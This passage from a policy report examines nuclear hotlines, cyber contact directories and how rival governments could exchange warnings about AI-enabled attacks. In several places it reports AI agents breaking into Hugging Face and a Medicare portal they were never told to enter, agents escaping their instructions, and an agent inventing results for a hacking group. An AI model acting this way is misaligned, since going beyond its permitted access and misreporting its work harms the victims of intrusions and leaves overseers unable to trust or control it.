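Russia suspended New START in February 2023, and the United States stopped sending its own notifications under the treaty that June. Both governments continued to use the Centers to notify each other of missile launches and to exchange test messages. A TIME reporter who visited the American centre watched messages from Moscow arrive every two hours, at a time when few other parts of the US government had such regular contact with Russia.

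The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) records that New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty accounted for about two-fifths of the American centre's messages in 2022. The launch and exercise agreements have no expiry date but produce far fewer notices, so the regular tests are now probably the main way US and Russian operators stay in practice.

The status of the leaders' hotline is less certain. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, answered "No" when a reporter asked whether it still functioned, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Russia "Kremlin Palace and White House Special Emergency Hotline Discontinued"*. He added, according to Magzter, that the two presidents now have a protected channel with video. Video brings back some of the risks that led planners to choose text in 1963.

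Military contacts between the United States and Russia have improved. On the day New START expired, they agreed to restore a high-level military channel suspended since 2021. The channel connects General Alexus Grynkewich, who commands American forces in Europe, with General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian general staff, according to gCaptain's *Military meeting with Russia and Ukraine* (2026). In November 2026 the presidents of Russia, China and the United States agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The three countries plan further talks, Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear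 Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, questions whether the old treaty-based approach can be rebuilt among three nuclear rivals.

### Whether hotlines prevent war

No nuclear war happened in the 18 years before the hotline opened, when several countries already had nuclear weapons, and none has happened since. With no nuclear wars between these states to compare, nobody can calculate how much a hotline lowers the risk. Much of the evidence is also secret. Simon and Simon know of 11 episodes in which one side used the hotline during the Cold War, but found the messages readily accessible for only one, the 1967 war.

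The best public example of the Centers' value dates from 11 September 2001. After the terrorist attacks, the United States raised the alert level of its forces, which Russia could have read as preparation for war. The Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so the deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, sent a message through the Centers that the alert was "not directed at Russia". The episode shows how useful a second, independent route can be, but not that the message prevented a confrontation, because relations were fairly good and President Putin was the first foreign leader to call President Bush with an offer of help.

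Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with a scare in January 1995. Norwegian scientists had told the Russian foreign ministry that they would launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached Russia's warning radar crews. President Yeltsin put nuclear forces on alert and considered his options for several minutes. Gottemoeller, who was the chief American negotiator of New START, and Zhukov think the Russian centre would have delivered the notice to the right people. That is plausible, since the centre is in the defence ministry, but someone there would still have had to pass it on. Some specialists doubt that Russia came close to launching anything.

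A hotline cannot help a government that does not realise its rival is frightened. The line was working throughout the scares of 1983, but American leaders did not know how worried Moscow was, and US intelligence did not fully examine the episode until 1990. A hotline also does not stop a leader who wants to make threats. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Role of Crisis Communications in the Russo-Ukrainian War* reports no public signs that Washington or Moscow used the line during the war in Ukraine.

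The evidence suggests that a direct link can correct a misunderstanding within an hour if one government sees the danger, both want to avoid a clash, and the message reaches someone who can act on it. The Liberty exchange met all of these conditions. A link costs little compared with the damage from even one such misunderstanding, so governments can justify keeping it without proof that it prevents wars.

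### How far the comparison with cyber attacks holds

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists who found the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI useful but incomplete. How well the comparison applies to links between governments depends largely on who can cause an incident, who can see it, who owns the technology and how much time there is to respond.

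In 1963 two governments controlled nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, so one hotline between them covered most of the danger. A cyber attack can start in almost any country and pass through several others. Linking every pair of the United Nations' 193 members would take 18,528 separate lines. Connecting each member to a central hub would take far fewer, and the American centre already works this way with its 50 or so partners. But a hub only helps if its members can agree on who runs it, and the most dangerous pairs of rivals will probably still want their own line.

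Missile launches are hard to hide. If Russia announces a test from the Barents Sea, American satellites can check the time and place, and each accurate notice gives the Americans some reason to believe the next one. Cyber intrusions are designed to be hidden, and a government that denies responsibility for one usually cannot prove its innocence. States also will not announce their cyber attacks or spying in advance. Some cyber messages can still be checked. If a German team sends Moscow the address of a malicious server, Russian technicians can look for it in their own records. Governments could also announce large cyber exercises in advance, much as they do with nuclear exercises.

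The biggest difference between nuclear and cyber hotlines is who owns the systems involved. When Armitage sent his message in 2001, the US government knew what its own forces were doing. In July 2026 it could not have given a similar assurance about the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because even OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. A cyber hotline therefore depends on companies reporting to their governments, which the nuclear links never needed. A government sending a message should also say what it has checked, for example that it has asked its military and intelligence agencies but not yet its AI developers.

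A missile can cross from one country to the other in about half an hour. The 1967 hotline would have left little of that time for a decision, so it was better suited to a political crisis lasting hours or days. Cyber attacks vary much more in length, from the hours of the Hugging Face break-in to the weeks the Medicare breach went unnoticed. Leaders cannot contain the fast ones, but once someone discovers an attack, even months after it began, they may have to decide quickly whether to accuse another state. Text messages are still suited to that decision. One participant in the Federation's meeting argued that slow human channels can calm a nuclear crisis, and the same is likely true while the evidence about a cyber attack is still changing.

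Most of the practical design of nuclear hotlines also suits a link for cyber incidents. Each end should be a named office with staff on duty at all hours who know which minister and which technical team to call. A first message could have fixed fields for when the incident was detected, which systems it affects, whether it is continuing, whether AI is suspected and what the sender wants the other side to do. The link should also have a backup that does not depend on the same networks, because a cyber attack could disable the line governments need to discuss it.

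Routine traffic may be the hardest feature of the nuclear channels to copy. Arms control treaties required thousands of messages a year, whereas an AI channel with a high threshold might go months without one. Its operators could keep it in use by testing it several times a day and exchanging a short monthly report on publicly known threats. They should also sometimes send a practice notification and time how long it takes to reach the official who would have to act on it, because Norway's 1995 notice of a rocket launch reached Moscow but not the people who needed it.

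## Contact points and hotlines for cyber incidents

Since 2013, governments have set up channels specifically for cyber incidents. Some connect two rival states directly, while others are directories that list whom to contact in each participating country. They usually include both technical contacts, who can examine the evidence of an attack, and political contacts, who can speak for their government.

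### The US–Russian agreement of 2013

In June 2013, Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced three communication links between their countries. The White House fact sheet on the agreement, *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*, lists the offices at each end.

| Link | American end | Russian end | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between response teams | US-CERT, in the Department of Homeland Security | Its Russian counterpart | Regular exchange of technical facts about malware that seems to come from the other country |
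| Between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | State Department | Ministry of Defence | Formal questions about incidents of national concern |
| Between the White House and the Kremlin, by secure voice line | Cybersecurity Coordinator | Deputy secretary of the Security Council | Managing a crisis that a cyber incident has caused |

The links suit different stages of an incident. Suppose malware in an American power company keeps contacting a server in Moscow. US-CERT could send the server's address to the Russian team. If the attack spread, American officials could ask through the Centers whether the Russian government knew anything about it. If the power failed and Washington suspected Russia, the White House coordinator could call the Russian Security Council. According to the presidents' joint statement (Obama administration, 2013), the link between the Centers is meant to reduce "the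 risk of misperception, escalation and conflict".

That link was easy to add because the Centers already had staff on duty at all hours. It has probably also lasted better than the other channels. A joint working group on cyber threats first met in Washington in November 2013, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission*. The United States suspended the commission's work in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. In April 2022 Oleg Khramov, a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, said that the United States had closed a channel for talks on cyber security. The Centers kept exchanging messages about missiles throughout.

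### The message of October 2016

In 2016 Russian intelligence stole and leaked emails from the Democratic Party, and hackers probed the election systems of American states. On 31 October, eight days before the presidential election, the US government sent Russia a message about the attacks on the state systems. The White House confirmed that it sent the message through the Centers, according to a New York Times report quoted by Election Law Blog.

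The press called the link a "red phone", but the message probably went by email. *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016), a specialist blog article, makes this point, and The Independent also describes the 2013 link as one for emails and attachments. Kremlin spokesman Peskov said the red phone was an ordinary line for calls between heads of state. VOA's *Kremlin* rated his claim false, but he may have meant a different line.

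According to NBC Philadelphia, the Americans wrote that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies to cyberspace, and that they would hold Russia to it. A senior intelligence official thought the message was muddled, according to emptywheel's *One Day After Senior Intelligence Official Leaks Details of “Red Phone” Call*. An official in Moscow could have read the message as a threat of war or as a statement of legal principle.

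The Washington Post reported in 2017 that Russia confirmed receipt the next day but answered only after the election, with a denial. In late December 2016, the United States expelled 35 Russian officials and imposed sanctions.

The exchange showed that the link could carry a message and return an acknowledgement within a day. It is unknown whether the warning changed anything. Stolen emails kept appearing online until the vote. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found no evidence that anyone had altered votes, but Russia may never have planned to. The message was also one of several warnings. Obama had confronted Putin in person in September, and the administration had publicly accused Russia on 7 October.

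This use of the link also differed from the one in the fact sheet. The two governments had set it up to ask questions, in case one of them misread an incident, but by October the Americans had already decided who was responsible. An accusation sent over the link can still be worthwhile, because the recipient knows that it is genuine and that the sender takes the matter seriously. But if most messages are accusations, the recipient may start to mistake honest questions for accusations too.

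American officials also described the message to journalists within weeks. A government that expects its answer to appear in the press will write it for the public, and is less likely to admit a mistake. Emptywheel noted that Russia cut back communications with the United States a day after the official's comments appeared, but relations were already so bad that the timing proves little.

### The US–Chinese hotline of 2015

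In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own firms. They also promised to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with cyber crime, and planned for ministers to review the results twice a year.

The hotline in this agreement was for raising problems with requests. If American investigators asked the Chinese police about a server in Shanghai and got no reply, a more senior American official could use the hotline to ask why. Officials from the two countries had met three times by the end of 2016. They agreed on guidelines for requests and held a tabletop exercise, in which they talked through an imaginary incident.

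In October 2017, under a new US administration, the United States and China said they intended to keep their hotline and use it for urgent cases. The dialogue that produced this statement did not meet again. By the end of 2018, American officials were openly accusing China of breaking its promise on trade secrets. There is no public record of either government using the hotline during a serious cyber incident.

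The hotline was weak probably because it depended on those meetings. Unlike the staff of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the Chinese and American officials had no permanent joint routine and no treaty that required one. The hotline was also part of an agreement on cyber crime, which made it awkward to use for discussing an attack that one side blamed on the other's army or intelligence service. The AI channel that the two countries agreed to set up in September 2026 therefore has little shared practice to build on.

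### Contact networks in Europe and Asia

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 member states, including the United States, Russia and Ukraine. It was the first regional organisation to adopt confidence-building measures for cyber security, which are voluntary steps that make a state's conduct easier for other states to understand. OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security* lists 11 measures from 2013 and five from 2016. None is legally binding, but all members have committed to them politically.

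Under measure 8 of the OSCE's 2013 decision, each state names contacts for cyber matters. States are asked to update the details every year, report any change within 30 days, and make sure that concerns can quickly reach officials responsible for national security. According to the OSCE, 98 percent of its members, all but one, have named at least one policy or technical contact.

A list of contacts goes out of date as people change jobs, so OSCE staff run communication checks, in which they message the contacts and see who replies. The first check took place in November 2016, according to an OSCE timeline. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2023) found that only a few organisations with contact directories ran such tests, which measure how long a contact takes to answer.

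The contacts also meet once a year, most recently in Vienna in June 2026. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, a study by the European policy institute interface, finds value in regional groups that bring together neighbours with strained relations. But belonging to the same network, as Russia and Ukraine do, is weak evidence that two countries cooperate, or even that their contacts write to each other.

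The ASEAN Regional Forum, which brings together Southeast Asian countries and outside powers including the United States, China and Russia, has its own directory of contacts. ASEAN is also building a regional incident response team to share technical information among its members.

### The UN directory

The United Nations runs the only directory of cyber contact points open to every country. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) traces the idea to a 2013 UN expert report. Governments agreed in 2022 to create the directory, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs launched it on 9 May 2024. Each state can name a diplomatic contact, usually in its foreign ministry, and a technical contact, usually in its national incident response team.

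Membership grew quickly and then slowed. At the launch, 92 states had named a contact, and Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) puts the number at 116 for the following February. By July 2026 it was 125, which left 68 of the UN's 193 members outside. These included some of the smallest states, which have the fewest other contacts. Kiribati and Nauru told the UN that month that they were still working on joining.

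For the first test, in June 2024, the Office for Disarmament Affairs emailed every contact and asked them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. In March 2025 it held a simulation exercise with UNIDIR and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technologies. Canada expected another in autumn 2026.

The UN's test for contacts, a reply within 24 hours, is a modest standard for AI-enabled attacks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face spread through its systems in about half that time. A contact who answers an email the next morning would pass the test but reply too late for a warning to limit the damage most effectively. States may not know how many contacts meet the standard. In July 2026 the Dominican Republic asked the UN to share the response figures, and Russia asked it to tell states the results so that they could deal with what Russia called "dead contacts".

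Since 2026 the directory of contact points has belonged to the Global Mechanism, which UNIDIR (2026) describes as a permanent forum for states to discuss digital technology and international security. It held its organisational session in March and its first full session in July, and its working groups are due to meet in December. The agreement that created the mechanism calls for regular tests and exercises. Because the mechanism is permanent, the directory has a lasting institution to maintain it. But the mechanism works by consensus, so a few states can block any change to how the directory operates.

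### How a request travels

Suppose someone attacks hospitals in Tonga through servers rented in Botswana, and the two countries' technicians have never worked together. Tonga's national team looks up Botswana's technical contact in the UN directory and writes to that contact directly, giving the servers' addresses and the times of the attack and asking for the records to be preserved. The UN supplies the contact details but does not investigate or decide who is right.

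Botswana's technical contact confirms receipt, checks the addresses and approaches the hosting company. If the company refuses to hand over its records, the police may have to take over, because a technical team usually can't compel anyone to release data. If Tonga's government wants to know whether Botswana will make a public statement, its diplomatic contact writes to Botswana's. The recipient may decline to answer at any step, because the arrangement is voluntary.

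Germany's foreign office is its diplomatic contact point, and its cyber security agency is its technical one. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, a transcript of the meeting on 23 July 2026, records Germany's account of a failed exchange with a state it did not name. The agency received a request from that state, confirmed receipt and recommended involving a second authority that could deal with it. The sender ignored the reply and kept sending identical messages.

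At the same meeting, Russia complained that some governments, particularly those that accuse other countries of cyber attacks, ignored its requests for political reasons. The two complaints might concern the same messages. Because the messages are private, outsiders cannot tell whether a government ignored a legitimate request or had already answered a pointless one.

A standard form could prevent some of these problems. The Office for Disarmament Affairs circulated an example in March 2025, but governments had not agreed on it by the July session. Thailand wanted fields for urgency and confidentiality. Russia thought the draft could work for diplomats but wanted more precise data for technicians. Singapore preferred to let states use the directory flexibly before setting more standards. The experience of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers supports using a short form with fixed fields. The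 form should include a field naming the authority that will handle the request and a reference number, which would have let Germany point to its earlier answer each time the same message arrived.

Governments also disagree about what the directory is for. Russia, which proposed it, presents it as an alternative to public accusations that Russia considers unfounded. In the 22 July transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), Britain argued that a state may decide against using the directory when an attack is clearly part of another government's deliberate campaign, and remains free to accuse that government publicly. If victims had to ask privately first, an attacker could delay an accusation by promising to investigate, but a victim that never asks may accuse the wrong state. Asking privately is most useful when the evidence traces an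 attack to a country but not to its government.

### The handover between technicians and diplomats

The handover of an incident between technical and political contacts has to work in both directions. Technicians refer an incident to political authorities when the response needs a decision they cannot make themselves, and those authorities send questions back when they need to know what conclusions the evidence supports.

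The handover can fail because technicians cannot commit their government. In the Tongan example, Botswana's technical contact might confirm within an hour that the servers are in the country. Tonga then asks Botswana to seize them and let Tongan investigators see what is on them. The technician has no authority to agree to either request. If nobody has told the technician whom to ask, Tonga may get no answer, and its ministers may take the silence as a refusal or even a sign of guilt.

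A hotline between diplomats can fail if they cannot judge the technical evidence. A diplomat who receives a list of IP addresses in a rival country may not know how little they prove about who was behind the attack, and may pass on a weak suspicion as a finding. Records from AI agents are especially easy to misread because an agent may have invented its results, as Claude sometimes did for the hacking group GTG-1002.

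Governments can reduce both risks before an incident. They can decide what technicians may do on their own, such as confirming receipt, preserving records and blocking addresses. They can also give every diplomatic contact a technical adviser on call at night. A message about a serious attack should go to both contacts at once, with a plain summary of how strong the evidence is. A shared severity scale also helps. The Dominican Republic reported that a common scale lets members of the Organization of American States see how serious another member's situation is.

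Exercises can expose a missing link between technicians and ministers. *Preparing for cyber crises before they occur* (Khotcholava, 2026) describes UNIDIR tabletop exercises in eight Asia-Pacific countries that let institutions test their plans and clarify who does what. A good exercise would include one question that a technician must refer to a minister and another that a minister must refer to a technician, and would measure how long each referral takes.

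In very small states, a single attack may occupy all the staff who would respond to it. Nauru explained that the same people often handle its cyber security, diplomacy and digital policy, so they need no handover between offices. Kiribati pointed out that every message from abroad takes time from the small team that defends its networks. A sender that floods such a team with requests can weaken the country's defence during an attack.

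This arrangement leaves out AI developers, so the diplomatic and technical contacts may not know whom to call at the company whose model carried out an attack. Dominioni records that during the negotiations, China and the United States were both cautious about proposals to give companies specific roles, such as dedicated private-sector contacts. Governments can reasonably keep companies out of a directory meant for states, but if they do, each country with large AI developers should make sure its technical contact can reach each of them at any hour.

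### Whether a list of contacts is worth having

Critics can point to a good deal of evidence that listing a contact in a directory does not ensure a response. According to Russia, some states have listed organisations that lack the authority to cooperate or the staff to answer at all hours. The Dominican Republic said its experience with other directories had shown that a listed contact may be unable to respond around the clock. It said direct technical cooperation between countries proved decisive during a ransomware attack on public services in its region. In its view, confidence-building measures help to prevent crises and make states readier to accept help, but are not necessarily tools for responding in real time.

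Supporters of the directories make more modest claims for them. The European Union regards the UN directory as a way to reach a government when no other contact exists, and wants states to keep using the channels that already work. On that view, the directory matters most to countries such as Nauru, whose first question in a serious incident is "who do we call?" It matters less to Germany, whose technicians can already reach many of their counterparts through FIRST or the EU's network.

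In the Medicare breach, OpenAI lacked a suitable contact and sent its warning to a public mailbox, although having the right address would have removed only a small part of the delay. As a company, OpenAI could not have used the UN directory, but a government that does not know whom to write to faces the same difficulty.

Any exchange requires at least a known contact, and a directory is a cheap way to provide one, as its defenders argue. But its critics are right that the number of members is a poor measure of success. Tonga's experience supports both points. When attackers hit its health system in 2025, Tonga quickly got help from partners it already knew, and it later joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly naming a culprit. A directory can help a country make such contacts, but officials have to use them before an attack to learn who answers and what that person can do.

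The UN could publish the share of contacts that answer each test within one hour, six hours and 24 hours, without naming states. It could also sometimes ask contacts to do a small task, such as finding the official who could order a server shut down, instead of just confirming receipt. A contact who can do this at night is much more useful than one who can only acknowledge an email.

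## Why a rival would send a warning, and why the other would believe it

A government that warns a rival about an AI-enabled attack gives away useful information and may embarrass itself. The recipient has to consider that the warning might be a lie. Even with a hotline staffed around the clock, both governments need a reason to use it honestly and a way to check the warnings they receive.

### Reciprocity between rivals

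Under reciprocity, each side gives warnings and help because it expects the same in return. This suits rivals because it doesn't depend on goodwill. But it works only if each government gains from the exchange, can tell whether the other is keeping its word, and expects the exchange to continue.

Invented figures help show when reciprocity works. Suppose that sending a warning does a government one unit of harm, through embarrassment and lost secrets, and that receiving one does it three units of good. If two governments each send the other one warning a year, each ends the year two units better off.

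One side may have to send more warnings than the other, though. OpenAI's agents carried out both the Hugging Face and the Medicare break-ins, and a country with more leading AI developers will probably have more accidents to admit. If it sent three warnings for every one it received, it would lose three units and gain three, so it would have no reason to continue.

But a government also benefits from its own warnings. If an American company's AI agent is inside a Chinese ministry's network, a prompt warning makes China less likely to blame the United States, which benefits the United States even if China never sends a warning in return. This benefit doesn't extend to warnings about a criminal group's attack, for which nobody would have blamed the sender. For those, governments could start with warnings about weaknesses they share. Experts interviewed in *Despite trust deficit, US and China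 explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) saw room for the two countries to cooperate on cyber security despite their rivalry and accusations of AI theft.

States also dislike revealing what their technology can do. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop of AI companies and researchers, suggests that governments can cooperate on making models safer without helping a rival build more capable ones, because the two kinds of research are largely separate. The separation is less clear for incident warnings, because they show what an AI agent managed to break into.

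When incidents stay hidden, a government cannot count the warnings it should have received, so it is hard to tell whether a rival is keeping its word. Even if the government discovers that a warning is missing, it may not know why. The rival may have withheld it, perhaps to protect an intelligence source, or may never have heard about the incident from the company responsible. In a commentary published with Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, the American specialist Colin Kahl also warns that the openness needed to check an agreement on AI could expose weaknesses and help spies.

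However, a government may keep its promise to send warnings even if it would rarely be caught breaking it. Suppose the exchange of warnings has a 90 percent chance of surviving from each year to the next. On average it will last nine more years, which are worth a total of 18 units to each government. Withholding one warning saves one unit. If discovery would end the exchange, a government that withholds a warning loses more than it gains, on average, once the chance of discovery exceeds one in 18, or about 6 percent. Intrusions do come to light later, when victims search old records or companies publish their findings.

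A joint review after each incident would make discovery more likely. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from an American policy institute, includes such reviews and notification procedures. Each government could show when it learned about the incident and when it told the other. Judging a rival on that delay would be fairer than faulting it for not reporting incidents its own officials had not heard about.

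A political rupture is harder to guard against. If the exchange had only a 50 percent chance of surviving each year, it would last one more year on average, worth two units. A government would then gain by withholding a warning unless the chance of discovery were above 50 percent. Governments have reason to be this pessimistic, since the United States suspended its working group with Russia on cyber threats in 2014, less than a year after its first meeting. Shoker and colleagues see an advantage in confidence-building measures that can start small and are easy to change or discard, but a government can also easily discard such measures in a quarrel.

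The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers kept working through worse disputes. Two governments could copy the centers' permanent routine and agree beforehand to keep exchanging warnings if they suspend other talks. When relations break down, warnings about third parties' attacks are likely to stop before reports of accidents by a government's own side. A government has more reason to report those accidents at such a time, because its rival is quicker to assume the worst.

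### What a bare denial is worth

Suppose AI agents running on servers in one country have broken into a power company in a rival country. From the evidence so far, the victim's government puts the chance of an accident at 40 percent and of a deliberate attack at 60 percent. The other government then sends a message claiming it was an accident.

How much this should change the victim's mind depends on how often a guilty government would make the same claim. Suppose the sender would say the attack was an accident 90 percent of the time if that were true, and 60 percent of the time if the attack were deliberate. The table applies these figures to 100 incidents. The last row assumes that an honest sender backs its claim with evidence, and that a sender that attacked deliberately could fake that evidence only 10 percent of the time.

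| | Accidents | Deliberate attacks | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 40 | 60 | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% |
| Sender claims an accident | 40 × 0.9 = 36 | 60 × 0.6 = 36 | 36 ÷ 72 = 50% |
| Sender claims an accident and adds evidence | 40 × 0.9 = 36 | 60 × 0.1 = 6 | 36 ÷ 42 ≈ 86% |

The bare claim raises the chance of an accident by only ten percentage points, because a guilty government would often say the same thing. With the evidence, the chance rises to about 86 percent. An innocent government should still send the bare claim if it has nothing better, because silence would make an accident seem less likely. The sender makes no claim after 4 accidents and 24 deliberate attacks, so a victim that hears nothing would put the chance of an accident at 4 in 28, or about 14 percent.

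If hostile relations had led the victim to initially put the chance of an accident at only 10 percent, the same evidence would raise that estimate to 50 percent. Governments in a crisis therefore need stronger evidence to reach the same conclusion than governments on reasonable terms. They will also have to guess at these figures because, as Sisson notes, there is no widely accepted way to estimate how likely an AI-powered military crisis is.

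Habtoor Research, a think tank, describes a scenario in which intruders steal defence data using AI tools available worldwide. The accused state issues a blanket denial and says nobody can reliably attribute cyber attacks. Some of the victim's officials see the theft as preparation for a wider conflict, while others fear retaliating against the wrong country. The denial gives neither group a reason to change its mind, and escalation becomes more likely.

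A warning about a single incident requires less trust than a broad agreement on military AI, because a government can check some kinds of evidence without trusting whoever sent them. Xiao Qian, a Chinese contributor to the discussion of Sisson's paper, considers rebuilding basic trust the only viable way forward for China and the United States, and that may be true for a broad agreement.

### Evidence that protects secrets

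A sender can offer evidence that the victim is able to compare with its own records.

| Evidence | What the victim can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts from the agent's logs | Whether the times and commands match its own records | The sender chooses the extracts |
| Suspended accounts | Whether activity from those accounts ends | The attacker may have others |
| An attack that stops when the sender says it will | Whether the activity ends at that time | A deliberate attacker could also stop |
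| A list of the systems the agents entered | Whether it reveals intrusions the victim had missed | The list may be incomplete |

The sender can do all of this without handing over a model, describing its own surveillance or naming other victims. In the power company example, the developer could release only the log entries about that company, with passwords and internal instructions removed.

The sender could still rewrite the logs before releasing them. To make this harder, it could include a hash of each hour's log in its first message. If the victim later asked about a particular hour, the sender would release that hour's log, and the victim could hash it again to confirm that nobody had changed it since the first message. The hashes don't rule out a forgery prepared before that message, but the forger would have had to guess which details the victim had recorded.

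Stopping an attack on time is only limited evidence that it was unintended, because a deliberate attacker can also control the machines. The sender's explanation is more persuasive if the sender also gives up things that a deliberate attacker would want to keep. A spy who has opened five ways into a network might reveal one to support a false story, but revealing all five would end the operation. A full list lets the victim close them all immediately, so it is useful even if the explanation is false.

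Governments could agree on the form of this evidence before they need it. Sun Chenghao, another Chinese contributor to the same discussion, wants crisis channels to include technical checks that distinguish real system failures from hostile acts, and suggests keeping detailed records of AI errors. Records that a developer kept before an incident would be more convincing than an explanation written afterward.

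*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) discusses proposals for auditable logs and for cryptographic identities that show which agent took an action. Such identities would help because a few people can run many agents. On Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, about 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million agent accounts. If an honest developer lost control of an agent, its identity could link it to the developer within minutes. An attacker would omit the identity or steal someone else's, so governments should draw no conclusion from a missing identity and should treat an unexpected one only as a lead to investigate.

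### "The AI did it" as an excuse

A state could deliberately attack with an AI agent and then claim the agent had malfunctioned. The incidents of 2026 made this excuse more believable, because agents broke into systems nobody had told them to attack. The excuse is also hard to disprove when the only complete record is in the accused country.

The more often guilty states claim that an attack was an accident, the less believable the claim becomes. If the sender in the invented example claimed an accident after 90 percent of deliberate attacks, as it does after real accidents, it would make the claim after 36 accidents and 54 attacks. The chance of an accident would then be 36 in 90, or 40 percent, the same as before the claim. Honest governments would also be believed less, which gives them a reason to support a standard of evidence that makes false claims harder.

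The victim can ask what people did before and after the agent acted, including what task the agent had, who gave it access to the internet, when someone first noticed the intrusion, and what happened to the stolen data. An honest developer can usually answer at least some of these questions within days. If the agent was looking for statistics on skin medicines, as in the Medicare case, its instructions and early searches should show that. A malfunction would explain very little if an agent spent three weeks copying plans for an air defence system and someone moved the plans to a military server.

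Repeated incidents should also make a claim of accident less believable. One unexplained accident at a power company may be bad luck, but a third incident at the same kind of target, after two promises to fix the problem, should make the victim doubt that it was an accident even before reading the new message. Even a true claim of accident does not settle who has to repair the damage. It mainly gives the victim a reason not to retaliate while the two governments work that out.

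### State responsibility for an AI agent

The Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) reproduces the main rules, drafted by the UN's International Law Commission. Courts treat many of the articles as customary law, which binds states through general practice, even though the articles are not a treaty. A state is responsible if an act or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. It must then stop the act and repair the damage.

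Some writers doubt that these rules fit AI agents. Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* argues that attribution and due diligence depend on identifiable human intent, which may be missing when software acts alone. But state responsibility does not generally require intent, although a particular obligation may. Legal and technical experts at a workshop were more confident in existing law. They concluded that AI makes cyber operations larger, more evasive and more widely available, but not so different in kind that existing law no longer works, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026). They mainly discussed war, and some thought that scholars should revisit the conclusion as the technology changes.

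When a state's own forces run an AI agent, the state has little legal basis for blaming the agent for the harm it causes. Suppose an army's cyber unit releases an agent to map a rival's telephone network and the agent cuts off a hospital's phones. The army is an organ of the state, and a state is responsible for what its organs do even when they exceed their authority or ignore instructions. The articles on state responsibility don't mention software, but the natural reading is that the agent is the army's tool and the state is responsible for releasing it. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* also discusses responsibility that arises before deployment, when a state fails to make sure that a system it develops or buys can comply with the law.

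The state might plead force majeure, which excuses a breach if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control made it materially impossible to meet the obligation. The excuse fails if the state helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk. A government that put an agent on the internet would probably fail on both grounds, especially now that there are well-documented cases of agents escaping their instructions.

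The result is usually different when a private company runs the agent. On the known facts, the break-in to the Medicare portal by OpenAI's agent is not legally attributable to the United States. OpenAI is not an organ of the United States, and it was not exercising governmental powers when its agent entered the portal. Its conduct would still be attributable if the government had instructed, directed or controlled the company, but nothing public suggests that it did. A government contract would not be enough, because the state has to direct or control the particular operation. The United States would also have been responsible if its government had later acknowledged the break-in and adopted it as its own, but it did not.

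That leaves Australia with a possible claim against the company. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds serious gaps in liability law, particularly for developers of AI models. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, says OpenAI became responsible for telling Australia the moment it found out what its agent had done, even though OpenAI had not intended it.

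These rules also affect what a government can safely write in a warning. Officials may fear that reporting a company's agent will make their state liable. A message that gives the facts does not adopt the company's conduct as the state's own, and two governments could state in their agreement that a warning is never an admission of responsibility. But a warning does show what the sender knew and when, and that knowledge may create a duty to act.

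### The disputed duty of due diligence

The Corfu Channel judgment against Albania refers to every state's "obligation not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts against other states' rights. Under this duty, which lawyers call due diligence, a state might be responsible for letting private agents continue an attack it never directed. According to *The Attribution of Omissions* (Schmid and Erceiş, 2023), attribution is simpler in such cases than many states realise. The failure to act is the state's own, so the victim does not have to prove a link between the state and the attackers.

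In 2015 a UN expert group included a version of this duty among its voluntary norms for cyberspace. According to UNIDIR (2023), whether the duty is also legally binding remains one of the main points of contention. *Due diligence*, by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence research centre in Estonia, collects individual governments' positions. Australia, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and several others treat the duty as binding, as does the African Union. Britain and Israel do not accept that such a rule exists for cyberspace, New Zealand is unconvinced, and Canada is still studying the question. *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, by Coco and de Souza Dias, rejects an all-or-nothing choice and describes a patchwork of protective duties from different parts of international law.

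The United States sees no proof of a general legal duty to address harmful activity coming from a state's territory, but believes that a state must take reasonable steps once someone notifies it of such activity. China's 2021 position is that no state shall knowingly allow its territory to be used for cyber activities that undermine national security or interests. This wording is broad and doesn't specify what a state must do. Still, the two positions are close enough that both governments could agree to act on credible warnings without settling whether the law already requires it.

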